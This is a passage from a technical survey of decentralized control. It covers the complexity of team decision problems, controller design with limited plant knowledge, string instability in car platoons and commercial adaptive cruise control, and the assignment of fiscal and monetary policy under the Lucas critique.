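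Some smaller team problems are easier than this but still hard. In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1982) studied two agents who each make one decision based on their own observation, without communicating, and whose decisions must be compatible. If each agent has two options, a polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether suitable rules exist. Fixing one agent's choice for one observation then either leaves the other's choice for a given observation open or settles it, so the consequences are easy to follow. If one agent has three options, the problem is NP-complete.

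Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also explained why computers had made so little progress on Witsenhausen's problem. They proved in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (1986) that its discrete version, in which the gap and the noise take finitely many values, is NP-complete.

Deciding whether local controllers can stabilize a plant can also be hard. Wang and Davison's theorem gives an easy test for a linear plant and linear controllers with memory. But Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved in 1997 that the question is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, when the controllers must use constant weights within given limits. Unlike the result for Dec-POMDPs, these NP results would no longer show that the problems are hard to compute if P turned out to equal NP.

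### Are the worst cases rare?

These theorems are all about the hardest cases, and many team problems are much easier, such as the partially nested problems of the last section. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues argue that exact methods can also do far better than the worst case suggests, and their solver supports this. It groups together observation histories that have the same implications for the rest of the game. In the tiger problem, after both agents have listened twice, there are 16 combinations of histories but only nine groups, because the order in which an agent heard left and right doesn't matter. The solver took 46 seconds to find optimal rules for six steps of this problem and ran out of time at seven. In a problem about two transmitters that share a channel, all histories fall into a single group at every step, and the solver found optimal rules for 900 steps.

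By 2026, exact solvers could solve the tiger problem for up to ten steps. Al-Husseini and colleagues report times of one second for eight steps, six seconds for nine and 271 seconds for ten. The ten-step time is remarkable given that there are 10⁹⁷⁶ pairs of rules, but it is 45 times the nine-step time. With free communication, each of the three lengths took less than a second.

Their results also show that the loss from not communicating varies greatly between problems. For two firefighters and three houses over five steps, the best value is −7.07 without communication and −6.98 with it. In a problem about aircraft and boats that evacuate patients, the values are almost the same over six steps (3.18 without communication and 3.20 with it), but over seven steps they are 3.27 and 6.62.

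Larger problems call for methods that don't guarantee an optimal result, and Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues mention some that handle hundreds of agents. These methods may well find good rules, but it is hard to know when they have. The value the agents could achieve with free communication is an upper limit that is easy to compute, but for ten steps of the tiger problem it is 60.5, while the true optimum is 15.2. An engineer whose rules scored 15 couldn't tell from this limit that they were close to optimal.

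Such methods can also fail badly on small problems. Aras and Dutech tried three general-purpose optimization programs on the tiger problem with three steps. Two found the optimal value of 5.19, but the third returned −45, which is what the agents get if both open the left door at every step without listening. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own actions. If one keeps opening the left door, the other never hears anything useful. The agents' average reward per step is then −15 if the second agent also opens the left door, −46 if it listens, and −100 if it opens the right door.

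Learning methods that adjust each agent's rule by trial and error can get stuck in the same place. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues note that one early method of this kind, which changes the rules gradually in the direction of higher reward, guarantees at best a local optimum. Good average results on test problems are compatible with the theorems, which only exclude a method that is both fast and reliable on every problem. (For methods that use random numbers, as most learning methods do, this conclusion also requires the widely held assumption that randomness adds little computing power.)

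### When each designer knows only one part of the plant

In a Dec-POMDP, the agents act separately, but one planner with the complete model can work out all their rules in advance. Cédric Langbort and Jean-Charles Delvenne asked in 2010 how well controllers can perform if each has its own designer, who knows only the part of the plant which that controller handles.

Suppose two subsystems have gaps x₁ and x₂, which change from one step to the next according to

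x₁(t+1) = s·x₂(t) + u₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = r·x₁(t) + u₂(t)

The cost is the sum of the squares of all gaps and actions over time. Both controllers can read both gaps while the system runs. But engineer 1 knows only s, and engineer 2 knows only r.

Suppose r = 10 and the system starts with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. If neither controller acts, x₂ will be 10 at the next step. If s = 0, x₂ has no further effect, and the best action is u₂ = −5, which removes half of the coming gap. The total cost is then 1 + 25 + 25 = 51, compared with 1 + 100 = 101 for removing the whole gap. But if s = 10, the remaining gap of 5 in subsystem 2 becomes a gap of 50 in subsystem 1. Even if controller 1 cancels that gap before it appears, the total cost rises to 2,551, whereas removing the whole gap at the start keeps it at 101. Since engineer 2 doesn't know s, the safe choice is to remove the whole gap, which engineers call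 a *deadbeat* rule.

Langbort and Delvenne judged design methods by their *competitive ratio*. *Optimal Control Design under Limited Model Information for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2012) defines this as the cost under a given design method divided by the best cost achievable with full knowledge of the plant, taken at its worst over all plants considered. Langbort and Delvenne found that, for plants like this one, no method based only on local knowledge can guarantee a ratio below 2.

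The example contains most of the proof. If engineer 2's method leaves any of the coming gap, a large enough s makes the cost an arbitrarily large multiple of the optimum. Any method that keeps the cost within a fixed multiple of the optimum must therefore be deadbeat in this example. When s is zero, the deadbeat rule has a cost of 101, compared with an optimum of 51, and the ratio between them approaches 2 as r grows.

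The deadbeat rule also never costs more than twice the optimum. If the coming gap has size d, removing it costs d², after which the system is at rest. Any other controller has a cost of at least d²/2, which comes from removing half the gap and leaving half. The initial gap adds the same cost to both, so the bound holds for the total.

Later work varied the assumptions. *Optimal Structured Static State-Feedback Control Design with Limited Model Information* (2011) gives a formula for other costs. If each squared gap has weight q, each squared action has weight ρ, and a unit of action changes the gap by at least ε, the ratio is

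1 + ρ/(qε²)

When all three equal 1, this is 2. It rises to 5 if actions are half as effective, and approaches 1 as their cost approaches zero.

The same paper considers engineers who know which subsystems affect which, but not how strongly. In the example, if engineer 2 knew that subsystem 2 affects nothing else, removing half of the gap would be safe. Two methods may have the same worst-case ratio even though one does better on many other plants. *Decentralized Disturbance Accommodation with Limited Plant Model Information* (2011) therefore uses a second criterion as well: one method *dominates* another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. The paper applies both criteria to plants with outside disturbances.

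The 2012 paper on discrete-time systems argues that planning for the worst possible neighbor makes controllers overcautious. The earlier studies plan this way because they assume that a designer knows nothing about the other subsystems. The 2012 paper instead treats the plant's parameters as random, so that a designer can plan for likely values.

Controllers can also learn about the rest of the plant while they run. *Adaptive Control Design under Structured Model Information Limitation* (2012) proves that adaptive controllers can reach a ratio of exactly 1, while linear controllers with fixed rules and local plant knowledge always stay above 1. The comparison uses the average cost over unlimited time, so high costs during the learning period don't count. The plant's equations also have to stay the same while the controllers learn them.

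## Lines of cars: each car under control, the traffic unstable

An engineer who designs a car's cruise control can test it behind another car, but can't know how many cars will later drive in a line behind it. That number matters. Even if every car follows the one ahead stably, a small change of speed at the front can grow from car to car until somebody far behind has to brake hard. Engineers call a line *string stable* if disturbances shrink as they pass back along it, and *string unstable* if they grow. (Orders can grow in a similar way along a supply chain, which a later section covers.)

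### Why errors grow when the gap is constant

Suppose each car measures only the gap to the car ahead and tries to keep it constant. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, proved that such a line is string unstable for any linear controller that all the cars share.

The cars start at rest with the correct gaps. If xᵢ is the distance car i has traveled since then, the error in its gap is eᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ. Let K be the transfer function of the controller, which turns this error into a command to the engine or brakes, and let H be that of the car, which turns the command into a position. Then xᵢ = HKeᵢ, and the same equation holds for the follower ahead, so

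eᵢ = HKeᵢ₋₁ − HKeᵢ

Solving for eᵢ gives

eᵢ = Teᵢ₋₁, with T = HK/(1 + HK)

Each car therefore multiplies the error of the car ahead by the same transfer function, T. If the error oscillates at ω radians per second, its size changes by the factor |T(iω)|, the absolute value of T at s = iω.

At zero frequency this factor is exactly 1. The engine and brakes control acceleration, which must be integrated twice to get position, so H contains the factor 1/s². As s approaches zero, HK grows without limit and T approaches 1. If the lead car accelerates steadily, all the followers must eventually accelerate at the same rate. Each follower's acceleration depends only on its own gap error, so they all need the same error.

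At very high frequencies |T| is close to zero, because a heavy car can't follow rapid movements. For the frequencies in between, Seiler and colleagues used a theorem by Middleton and Goodwin. If H has the factor 1/s² and the feedback loop formed by the car and its controller is stable, then

∫₀^∞ ln|T(iω)| dω/ω² ≥ 0

The logarithm is negative at high frequencies, where |T| is below 1, so it must be positive at some other frequency, where |T| exceeds 1.

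When the lead car speeds up, the second car reacts late, so for a while it is slower and the gap widens. To restore the original gap, it must then drive faster than the lead car. The third car has to follow this larger change in speed and amplifies it further.

For one realistic car and controller, Seiler and colleagues calculated a peak factor of 1.21, for oscillations that last about seven seconds. They also simulated six cars with 5-meter gaps as the leader accelerated from rest to 20 meters per second. The last car had the largest gap error.

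The peak factor compounds like interest:

| Peak factor per car | After 5 cars | After 10 cars | After 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 1.21 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 45 |
| 0.605 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |

If the peak is 1.1, a one-meter oscillation in the first gap grows to 6.7 meters after 20 more cars, which is more than the entire gap if the cars are 5 meters apart. A driver might not notice that their own car amplifies the movements of the car ahead by a tenth.

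The errors grow because many cars follow one another in a single line and each reacts only to the one ahead. None of the obstacles from the earlier sections causes this growth. The line has no unstable fixed mode. Its modes are those of a single car and its controller, repeated once for every follower, and in Seiler and colleagues' example they all die away. Every car therefore eventually settles, however long the line is, but the error can first become very large. The cars also have no conflicting goals, since a smooth ride would suit all of them.

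### Time gaps, radio and looking both ways

The usual remedy is a *time gap*, a target distance that grows with speed. A car that falls behind while the leader accelerates doesn't have to catch up completely, because its target distance is larger at the higher speed. The mathematical reason, given in *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018), is that a time gap leaves only one factor 1/s where the integral theorem requires two.

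The time gap must be large enough for the controller. Suppose a car's acceleration is

k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − h × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

where h is the time gap in seconds. The transfer function from the speed of the car ahead to the car's own speed is then

T = (k₂s + k₁)/(s² + (k₂ + k₁h)s + k₁)

Comparing the sizes of the numerator and the denominator at s = iω shows that |T| never exceeds 1 exactly when

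k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, a constant gap (h = 0) gives a peak amplification of about 1.15, and a time gap of 0.45 seconds is enough to remove the amplification. A car that responds more gently needs a longer time gap. At 30 meters per second, each additional second of time gap adds 30 meters of road between cars.

*About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (2018) proves that no constant time gap, however long, meets the stricter standard that the combined error of all the cars stay within a fixed limit, no matter how many cars there are. T still equals 1 at zero frequency, so very slow errors pass from car to car almost undiminished, and every additional car adds to the total.

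Some formations need a constant distance. Seiler and colleagues mention aircraft that fly in formation to save fuel, where the saving depends strongly on sideways spacing. The leader can broadcast its position by radio. If each follower gives equal weight to its error relative to the car ahead and its error relative to the leader, with the same total response as before, T is halved at every frequency. The peak in their example falls from 1.21 to 0.605, and the original error almost disappears after 20 cars. This calculation assumes the radio message arrives instantly, but real messages have the delays discussed in the section on aircraft in formation.

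Followers could also ignore the car ahead and use only the leader's position. No error would then pass from car to car, but if one car slowed unexpectedly, the car behind wouldn't react. Seiler and colleagues therefore recommend that followers use both the leader's position and that of the car ahead.

Seiler and colleagues proved that also watching the car behind can't replace radio if every car responds equally to the gaps in front and behind and its controller doesn't accumulate past errors. The cars then behave like a train with elastic couplings, in which the first coupling has to pull everything behind it. A headwind that stretches the gap by 10 centimeters when one car follows the leader stretches the first gap by 2 meters when 20 cars follow. Seiler and colleagues left open whether controllers that accumulate past errors would avoid the problem.

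### Cruise control on the road

*Adaptive cruise control*, now common in ordinary cars, measures the distance to the car ahead and adjusts the speed. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In most of the tests, one car with its cruise control on followed a lead car that made planned speed changes. The researchers fitted a model like the one above, with an added sensor delay, to each car at both the shortest and the longest following distance the driver could select.

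All seven models were string unstable at both settings. The fitted time gaps were between 0.54 and 2.05 seconds, but the cars responded gently, with k₂ between 0.12 and 0.34. This put k₁h² + 2k₂h between 0.3 and 0.9, far below the required 2. The full-size sedan had a time gap of 0.82 seconds at its shortest setting. With the same responses, it would need at least 2.5 seconds to be string stable, or about 3.5 with the sensor delay included.

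Gunter and colleagues then drove seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car, all at the shortest setting. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the last one dropped below 25 miles per hour, the speed at which its cruise control switched off and returned control to the driver. The initial 6 mile-per-hour drop in speed had grown to a drop of 25, an average increase of 23% per car. The fitted model had underestimated this instability, predicting that the last car would slow only to about 34 miles per hour.

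The consequences differ between car models. In simulations of the same slowdown, one mid-size SUV's cruise control switched off in lines of more than four cars, while a hybrid hatchback's stayed on in lines of up to 15. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) had earlier found that a 2015 electric car was string unstable, but that moderately long lines of such cars would still damp some disturbances. The tests didn't compare cruise control with human drivers, who may amplify disturbances even more.

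A test with only two cars could have detected the instability, because T describes how each car responds to the one ahead. A test that checks only whether the follower is safe and comfortable would miss it.

### A traffic jam on a ring

Human drivers produce the same kind of growth. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment in which 22 cars drove around a flat, single-lane ring 230 meters long. The ring had no junctions, traffic lights or narrow sections, and the drivers started with equal gaps. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that the cars at first moved evenly and at the same speed, but a jam appeared after roughly ten minutes. It then traveled backward around the ring at about the speed of jams on real highways.

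A disturbance on a straight road eventually leaves the end of the line of cars, but on a ring it returns to the car that started it and can keep growing until the cars are stopping and starting. The cars' tendency to amplify disturbances thus becomes a growing mode of the whole system.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-meter ring and controlled the speed of one of them. They told the other drivers to close any gap ahead, so that these drivers wouldn't smooth the traffic themselves. Once a wave had formed, the controlled car drove at roughly the average speed of the traffic. It let a gap open when the car ahead sped up and closed it when that car slowed down.

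They tried this in three ways. In experiment A, a computer followed a target speed set from outside. In B, a trained driver did the same. In C, the computer used only the car's own measurements, and the target was the car's average speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap.

| Measure | Experiment A | Experiment B | Experiment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed, m/s | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
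| Fuel, liters per 100 km | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking, events per car per km | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Traffic flow, cars per hour | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

In each pair, the first number is from the period just after the wave appeared and the second is from the best period under control, so the comparison somewhat overstates the controllers' effect. Each experiment was also a single run of less than ten minutes. But in A and B the wave returned when the controlled car went back to ordinary driving, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

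In experiment C, a car with only local information calmed the traffic but did not increase the flow. The best result in experiment A depended on a well-chosen target speed. At 7.5 meters per second, the controlled car matched the average speed of the traffic almost exactly, but at 8 it was too fast, kept catching up with the car ahead, and brought the wave back.

The improvement in A also raised the average speed on the ring from about 6.3 to 7.2 meters per second, because the cars no longer lost time stopping and starting. The drivers had caused the jam together, even though each followed the car ahead as instructed.

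### One hundred cars in Nashville

Drivers on a ring can't change lanes or leave, so the result may not carry over to a highway. In November 2022 a group of universities, working with Nissan and the state of Tennessee, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The test used 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues in ordinary traffic over five days, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*.

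Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, measured the effect of one of these vehicles in dense traffic. It drove in one of four lanes, and cameras along the road recorded all the vehicles around it. Speeds varied less over time and between vehicles, as they had on the ring. This is evidence that one car can smooth nearby traffic even when others can change lanes, but it doesn't show how much 100 such cars would improve a whole highway.

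Stop-and-go waves were still common on that road in 2024, when 276 cameras recorded traffic along 4.2 miles of Interstate 24 on weekday mornings over nine weeks. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses these recordings to study how far smoothing the waves could reduce emissions.

### Long formations that wander

A line of cars can be string-stable, meaning that a disturbance doesn't grow as it travels along the line, and still have another problem that gets worse as the line gets longer. In *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks*, Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2011) studied formations in which every vehicle constantly receives its own small random pushes, such as from wind or bumps in the road, and corrects its position using only measurements of its near neighbors. They found that neighbors stay fairly well spaced while the formation as a whole slowly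 stretches and contracts like an accordion.

Suppose vehicles travel in a ring, each vehicle's acceleration is the sum of the differences in position and speed between it and its two neighbors, and the random pushes have unit strength. With 10 vehicles, the standard deviation of a gap between neighbors is 0.64 meters, and that of a vehicle's position relative to the average of the formation is 0.87 meters. With 100 vehicles, these rise to 2.0 and 26 meters, so the deviation in position is about thirty times as large in a formation ten times as long.

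Long waves cause most of this movement. If a vehicle has drifted ahead together with its neighbors, it measures only tiny differences and hardly corrects its position. The longer the stretch that drifts together, the weaker the correction, so random pushes accumulate for longer before the correction takes effect.

Bamieh and colleagues extended the analysis to grids with more dimensions. They treated two kinds of dynamics. In *consensus* problems, each controller directly sets how fast its own state changes. An example is a network of file servers that shift files to less busy neighbors while users add and delete files at random. In vehicle formations, controllers set the acceleration, so the effect on position comes later. The table gives the growth of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, with the total number of nodes N:

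| Dimension of the network | Consensus | Vehicles that measure only relative position and speed | Vehicles that also know their true speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a line) | N | N³ | N |
| 2 (a flat grid) | log N | N | log N |
| 3 (a solid grid) | Bounded | N^(1/3) | Bounded |
| 4 | Bounded | log N | Bounded |
| 5 or more | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded |

"Bounded" means the variance stays below a fixed limit no matter how many nodes the network has. In a line of vehicles that measure only relative quantities, doubling the number of vehicles multiplies the variance by about eight.

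The dimension matters because it determines how firmly the rest of the network holds a group of nodes in place. In a line, a group connects to the other nodes only at its two ends, whether it has ten members or a thousand. In a two-dimensional grid, a larger square of nodes has a longer edge and so more links to the nodes around it. In a three-dimensional grid, the number of links grows even faster with the size of the group.

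Bamieh and colleagues proved that better-chosen weights can't improve on these rates. Their result covers every linear rule without memory that treats all nodes alike, responds symmetrically to neighbors within a fixed distance, and uses limited control effort. Stronger responses would reduce the variance, but to keep it bounded as the line grows, the responses would have to strengthen without limit.

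To check that this wandering was not string instability, they simulated 100 vehicles twice with the same rules. When random pushes acted on all the vehicles, the formation stretched and compressed like an accordion. When they acted only on the lead vehicle, the disturbance did not grow along the line. A designer who tested only the response to the leader's movements would therefore not discover that the formation can't hold its shape.

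The limit disappears if every vehicle can measure both its true speed and its true position relative to a common moving grid. The variance is then bounded in every dimension, because each vehicle can correct its own drift without waiting for a difference from its neighbors to appear. With only a speedometer, the variance in a line grows as N instead of N³. Air resistance has the same effect, because it slows a vehicle according to its true speed.

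Tegling, Mitra and colleagues (2017), in *On Fundamental Limitations of Dynamic Feedback Control in Regular Large-Scale Networks*, asked whether memory could make up for the missing information. They gave each controller one extra variable to store past errors and let it share that variable with its neighbors. For consensus, and for vehicles that measure only relative quantities, the growth rates stayed the same. For vehicles that know their true speed, a suitable controller with memory can in theory keep the variance bounded even in a line. But this requires noiseless speed measurements, because the controller would also accumulate any measurement errors.

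## Fiscal and monetary policy set by separate authorities

In most countries the government sets taxes and spending (*fiscal policy*) and a central bank sets interest rates (*monetary policy*). The two authorities use different instruments to influence the same economy, and they often have different priorities. McFadden (1969), in *On the Controllability of Decentralized Macroeconomic Systems*, pointed out that such institutions have limited information about both the economy and each other's actions.

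### The economy as a plant

Economists began to borrow engineers' methods in the 1950s. *The Contribution of Control Theory to the Analysis of Economic Policy*, by Neck, credits the first attempt to Tustin, an electrical engineer who in 1953 drew economic models as block diagrams, like circuits. A. W. Phillips, an engineer turned economist, then found that stabilization policies that seemed sensible could make simple model economies unstable. From 1972, the staff of the US Federal Reserve Board used optimal control to advise on the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. By 1976, according to Kendrick's *Applications of Control Theory to Macroeconomics*, researchers had applied control theory to about fifty models of national economies, some with more than three hundred equations.

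Two equations are enough to show the main difficulty. Take a country with a fixed exchange rate. Let y be its output gap, the amount by which production exceeds its full-employment level, and let b be its external balance, the surplus in its payments with the rest of the world. Both should be zero. Let g be government spending and r the interest rate, each measured from the level that would put both targets at zero. In invented units,

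y = g − 0.5r

b = −0.5g + r

An extra unit of spending raises output by one unit and worsens the external balance by half a unit, because people spend part of their income on imports. A higher interest rate lowers output and improves the balance. Lower output reduces imports, which accounts for 0.25 of the improvement, and the higher return attracts foreign capital, which accounts for the other 0.75.

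Under Jan Tinbergen's counting rule, from a 1952 book, a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. This country has two of each, and only g = r = 0 meets both targets. If foreign capital did not respond to interest rates, the second equation would be b = −0.5g + 0.25r, which equals −0.5y. No combination of spending and interest rates could then change the balance without changing output, so the two would count as one independent instrument.

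The rule applies to targets that a government wants to hold. Buiter and Gersovitz's *Issues in Controllability and the Theory of Economic Policy* showed that weaker conditions are enough if the economy only has to reach its targets at some moment. For example, a driver who can only speed up and slow down can pass a given point at a given speed, but can't stay there while moving.

### Which authority should correct which target?

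Tinbergen's rule establishes that the right settings exist, but not that the authorities will find them, as Mundell (1962) pointed out in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*. Suppose nobody knows the right settings, and each authority watches one target and adjusts its policy instrument until that target is met. Mundell's *assignment problem* is to decide which authority should watch which target.

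Suppose the country starts at full employment with an external deficit of 1, and the authorities take turns. In the matched arrangement, the central bank first corrects the external balance, then the government corrects output. In the swapped arrangement, the government first corrects the external balance, then the central bank corrects output.

| After | Matched: output gap | Matched: balance | Swapped: output gap | Swapped: balance |
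|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| First move | −0.5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Second move | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −4 |
| Third move | −0.13 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Fourth move | 0 | −0.06 | 0 | −16 |

Under the swapped roles, the government cuts spending to end the balance-of-payments deficit and causes a recession. The bank then cuts the interest rate to end the recession, which drives capital abroad and leaves the deficit four times as large.

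Taking turns is not what causes the instability. If both authorities adjust continuously in the matched arrangement, at speeds k₁ and k₂, then

g' = −k₁y and r' = −k₂b

and the rates of the two modes are the solutions of

s² + (k₁ + k₂)s + 0.75k₁k₂ = 0

The solutions of such an equation have negative real parts exactly when both coefficients after s² are positive. The economy therefore settles at every pair of positive speeds. In the swapped arrangement,

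g' = k₁b and r' = k₂y

s² + 0.5(k₁ + k₂)s − 0.75k₁k₂ = 0

The last coefficient is negative for every pair of positive speeds, so one mode always grows. If both speeds are 1, this mode grows at a rate of 0.5 and doubles about every 1.4 units of time. If the authorities adjusted more cautiously, it would grow more slowly but would still grow.

Under the swapped roles, the fiscal authority cuts spending to reduce the deficit, and the monetary authority cuts the interest rate to raise output. Each is right about the effect of its own instrument. But when a country has both a recession and a deficit, spending and the interest rate may both be too low already, and each authority still cuts further.

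Mundell recommended pairing each policy with the target it influences most relative to the other policy. In the example, the interest rate affects the balance twice as strongly as it affects output, while spending affects output twice as strongly as it affects the balance. This difference comes entirely from foreign capital, because both policies change imports in proportion to output. *Fiscal and Monetary Policy for Internal and External Balance* reports a common criticism that a higher interest rate may attract capital only once, while investors rearrange their portfolios. The 0.75 in the example would then fade, and the bank would have to keep raising the rate to keep capital coming in.

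### An authority that acts against its own target

The swapped roles can work with different responses. If k₁ = 2 and k₂ = −1, the equation for the rates becomes

s² + 0.5s + 1.5 = 0

Both solutions have a real part of −0.25, so the economy swings around its targets and settles. The swapped arrangement therefore has no fixed mode, and even constant weights can stabilize it.

However, k₂ = −1 means that the bank raises interest rates in a recession and cuts them in a boom. A bank responsible only for output would have no reason to do this unless it knew how the government was responding. The speeds must have opposite signs and a positive sum, so exactly one authority must act against its own target, and more slowly than the other acts toward its own. If both authorities reversed their responses in an attempt to help, the economy would be unstable again.

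Buiter and Eaton (1980), in *Policy Decentralization and Exchange Rate Management in Interdependent Economies*, concluded that the instability comes from choosing the responses separately rather than from the assignment of targets. They also showed that sharing data would not be enough. Suppose both authorities observe y and b and may respond to both. One of the two conditions for stability changes sign if the government reverses its whole rule, so any rule for the bank that works with one government rule fails with the opposite one. The bank therefore has to know the government's rule as well as the state of the economy.

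With more levers and targets, stable pairings still exist. Varaiya cites McFadden's paper as an economic case of agents who each try to hold their own variable at a preset target. McFadden cites a 1958 theorem by Fisher and Fuller about stabilizing a system by changing only the speed and sign of each adjustment. It implies that if a country has as many independent levers as targets, at least one way of pairing each lever with its own target is stable at suitable speeds. Some speeds may have to be negative, and some authorities may have to respond much faster than others. The theorem doesn't show how separate authorities would arrive at those speeds.

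Masanao Aoki studied dynamic versions of the assignment problem in 1976. *An application of decentralized control theory to an economic policy model* (2013) showed that a government and a central bank with separate targets, and possibly different information, can stabilize a model of unemployment and inflation.

### Overlapping goals and conflicting goals

A real central bank cares about more than one economic variable. In *Decentralized Stabilization Policies* (Kydland, 1976), both authorities care about output and the external balance but weight them differently. Each also dislikes abrupt changes in policy, and each chooses the best rule for itself given the other's rule.

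Kydland applied this to a small model of the 1963 US economy, with output at $551 billion and a target of $580 billion. The government controlled its deficit and the Federal Reserve controlled the interest rate. When each authority gave more weight to the target that its instrument influenced relatively strongly, the economy quickly approached its targets for output and the external balance. Swapping the weights, which corresponds to Mundell's wrong assignment, made the approach much slower, but the economy remained stable. With random shocks, the swap more than doubled the variance of output but hardly changed the variance of the external balance.

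Overlapping goals can help even if the authorities don't anticipate each other. In the swapped example, suppose each authority gives its main target a weight of 1 and the other target a weight of w, and adjusts its lever in whatever direction reduces the weighted sum of squares. The responses are then

g' = 0.5b − wy and r' = 0.5y − wb

and the mode that used to grow has a rate of 0.25 − 0.5w. The economy settles if each authority gives the other's main target more than half the weight of its own.

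Kydland also asked whether authorities that start with wrong beliefs about each other would reach their equilibrium rules. Each repeatedly chose its best response to the other's latest rule. The rules converged under both sets of weights, though much more slowly when the weights were exchanged. If the government announced its decision first and the Federal Reserve then responded, both did slightly better, and the government's losses fell by about 3.5%.

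The authorities in Kydland's model want the same values for output and the balance. *The Cost of Conflicting Objectives in Policy Formulation* (Pindyck, 1976) studied a sharper conflict, in which the government cared only about inflation and the central bank only about unemployment. When goals differ this much, there is no single cost to minimize and so no single centralized benchmark. Pindyck therefore measured each authority's cost by its own standard, first with the other authority held close to a planned path and then with it free to pursue its own goal.

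In a model of the US economy from 1957 to 1962, the government's freedom to set its own policy multiplied the value of the central bank's loss function by 2.47, while the bank's freedom to do the same raised the government's by only 4%. The government cut spending to hold down prices, and the bank increased the money supply faster to compensate, but unemployment still rose. The government could act on its goal more quickly because changes in the money supply took several quarters to affect output.

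These numbers depend on the model's assumption that the government can change its spending every quarter, which real governments can't easily do. Pindyck expected a more realistic limit on spending changes to reduce the government's advantage. During a similar conflict in 1974 and early 1975, with the roles reversed, the government didn't have the advantage that the model predicts.

*Optimal economic stabilization policies under decentralized control and conflicting objectives* (Pindyck, 1977) gave the methods behind these calculations. In Pindyck's results, conflict between the authorities did the most damage in the first four to six quarters, after which they gradually reached a compromise without negotiating. If they revise their goals every year, however, the damaging early period keeps starting again.

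Conflicting goals also limit where the results about teams apply. Neck argues that the team model suits government bodies that share an objective, but not independent central banks, trade unions or employers' associations, which have objectives of their own. Their interaction is a game, and as in Witsenhausen's problem, each party's rule can be the best response to the others' while the outcome is still poor for all of them.

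### The Lucas critique

The models so far treat households and firms as part of the plant. But households and firms also make decisions, using their own information and their expectations of what the authorities will do. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this undermined the usual way of evaluating economic policies.

An econometric model of the time predicted the next state of the economy from its current state and current policy:

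yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state, x is policy, ε stands for random shocks, and θ is a list of constants that economists estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, they would keep θ fixed and calculate the result. Lucas objected that θ partly describes people's behavior, which depends on the policy they expect. A new rule for x therefore changes θ, so economists can't use the old estimates to predict the rule's effects.

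Inflation is the standard example. Suppose output rises only when inflation is higher than people expected, because they have already agreed on wages:

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If inflation has varied randomly around 2% for years, people expect 2%. An economist who fits a line to the data finds that the output gap equals 0.5 × inflation − 1, and predicts that 6% inflation would raise output by 2%. The first year of 6% inflation might do so. Once people expect 6%, the output gap returns to zero while inflation stays at 6%, and the fitted equation becomes 0.5 × inflation − 3.

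The same mistake can make an unstable economy look stable. Suppose a gap x follows

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + (the uₜ₊₁ that people now expect)

where u is policy. With no policy, the gap grows by 20% per period. Now let the central bank follow the rule u = −0.25x, apart from small random departures. People know the rule, so they expect the next u to be −0.25 times the next x. Substituting this and solving for xₜ₊₁ gives

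xₜ₊₁ = 0.96xₜ + 0.8uₜ

An economist would find this equation in the data. It predicts that the gap would shrink by 4% per period if the bank stopped responding altogether, but the gap would actually grow by 20% because people would stop expecting the bank to correct it. Their confidence in the rule helped keep the economy stable, and the economist mistook that effect for a property of the plant.

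The Corfmat-Morse strategy could treat the other stations as part of the plant because they followed constant rules. Households and firms don't follow constant rules, so a central bank that changes its own rule may also change the system it is trying to control. Kydland explicitly assumed that the rest of the economy would keep its decision rules so that he could study only the two authorities, but he noted that rational people might change their rules.

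Expectations also keep some plans from being credible. A government may do best by promising 2% inflation, but once workers have signed contracts based on that promise, it can raise output by allowing 6%. Workers who foresee this won't believe the promise. Kydland encountered the same problem when the government announced a plan for all future periods, because the plan that was best at the start was no longer best later. The equilibrium with an announcement therefore includes only decisions that the government would still want to make when the time came.

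These arguments damaged control theory's reputation among economists. Neck quotes a 1973 *Business Week* article that called control theory a "mathematical supertool" and an economist who asked in 1985 whether economic policy and control theory were a "failed partnership".

### Policy when people anticipate it

Control can still be possible under the Lucas critique. In the example with a growing gap, a designer who knew the factor of 1.2 and how expectations enter the equation could correctly calculate the effect of any rule. But the designer would get 0.96 and 0.8 from the data, and would need a theory of how people form expectations to recover the underlying numbers. Neck considers dynamic game theory the most promising approach, because it treats everyone who reacts to policy as a player.

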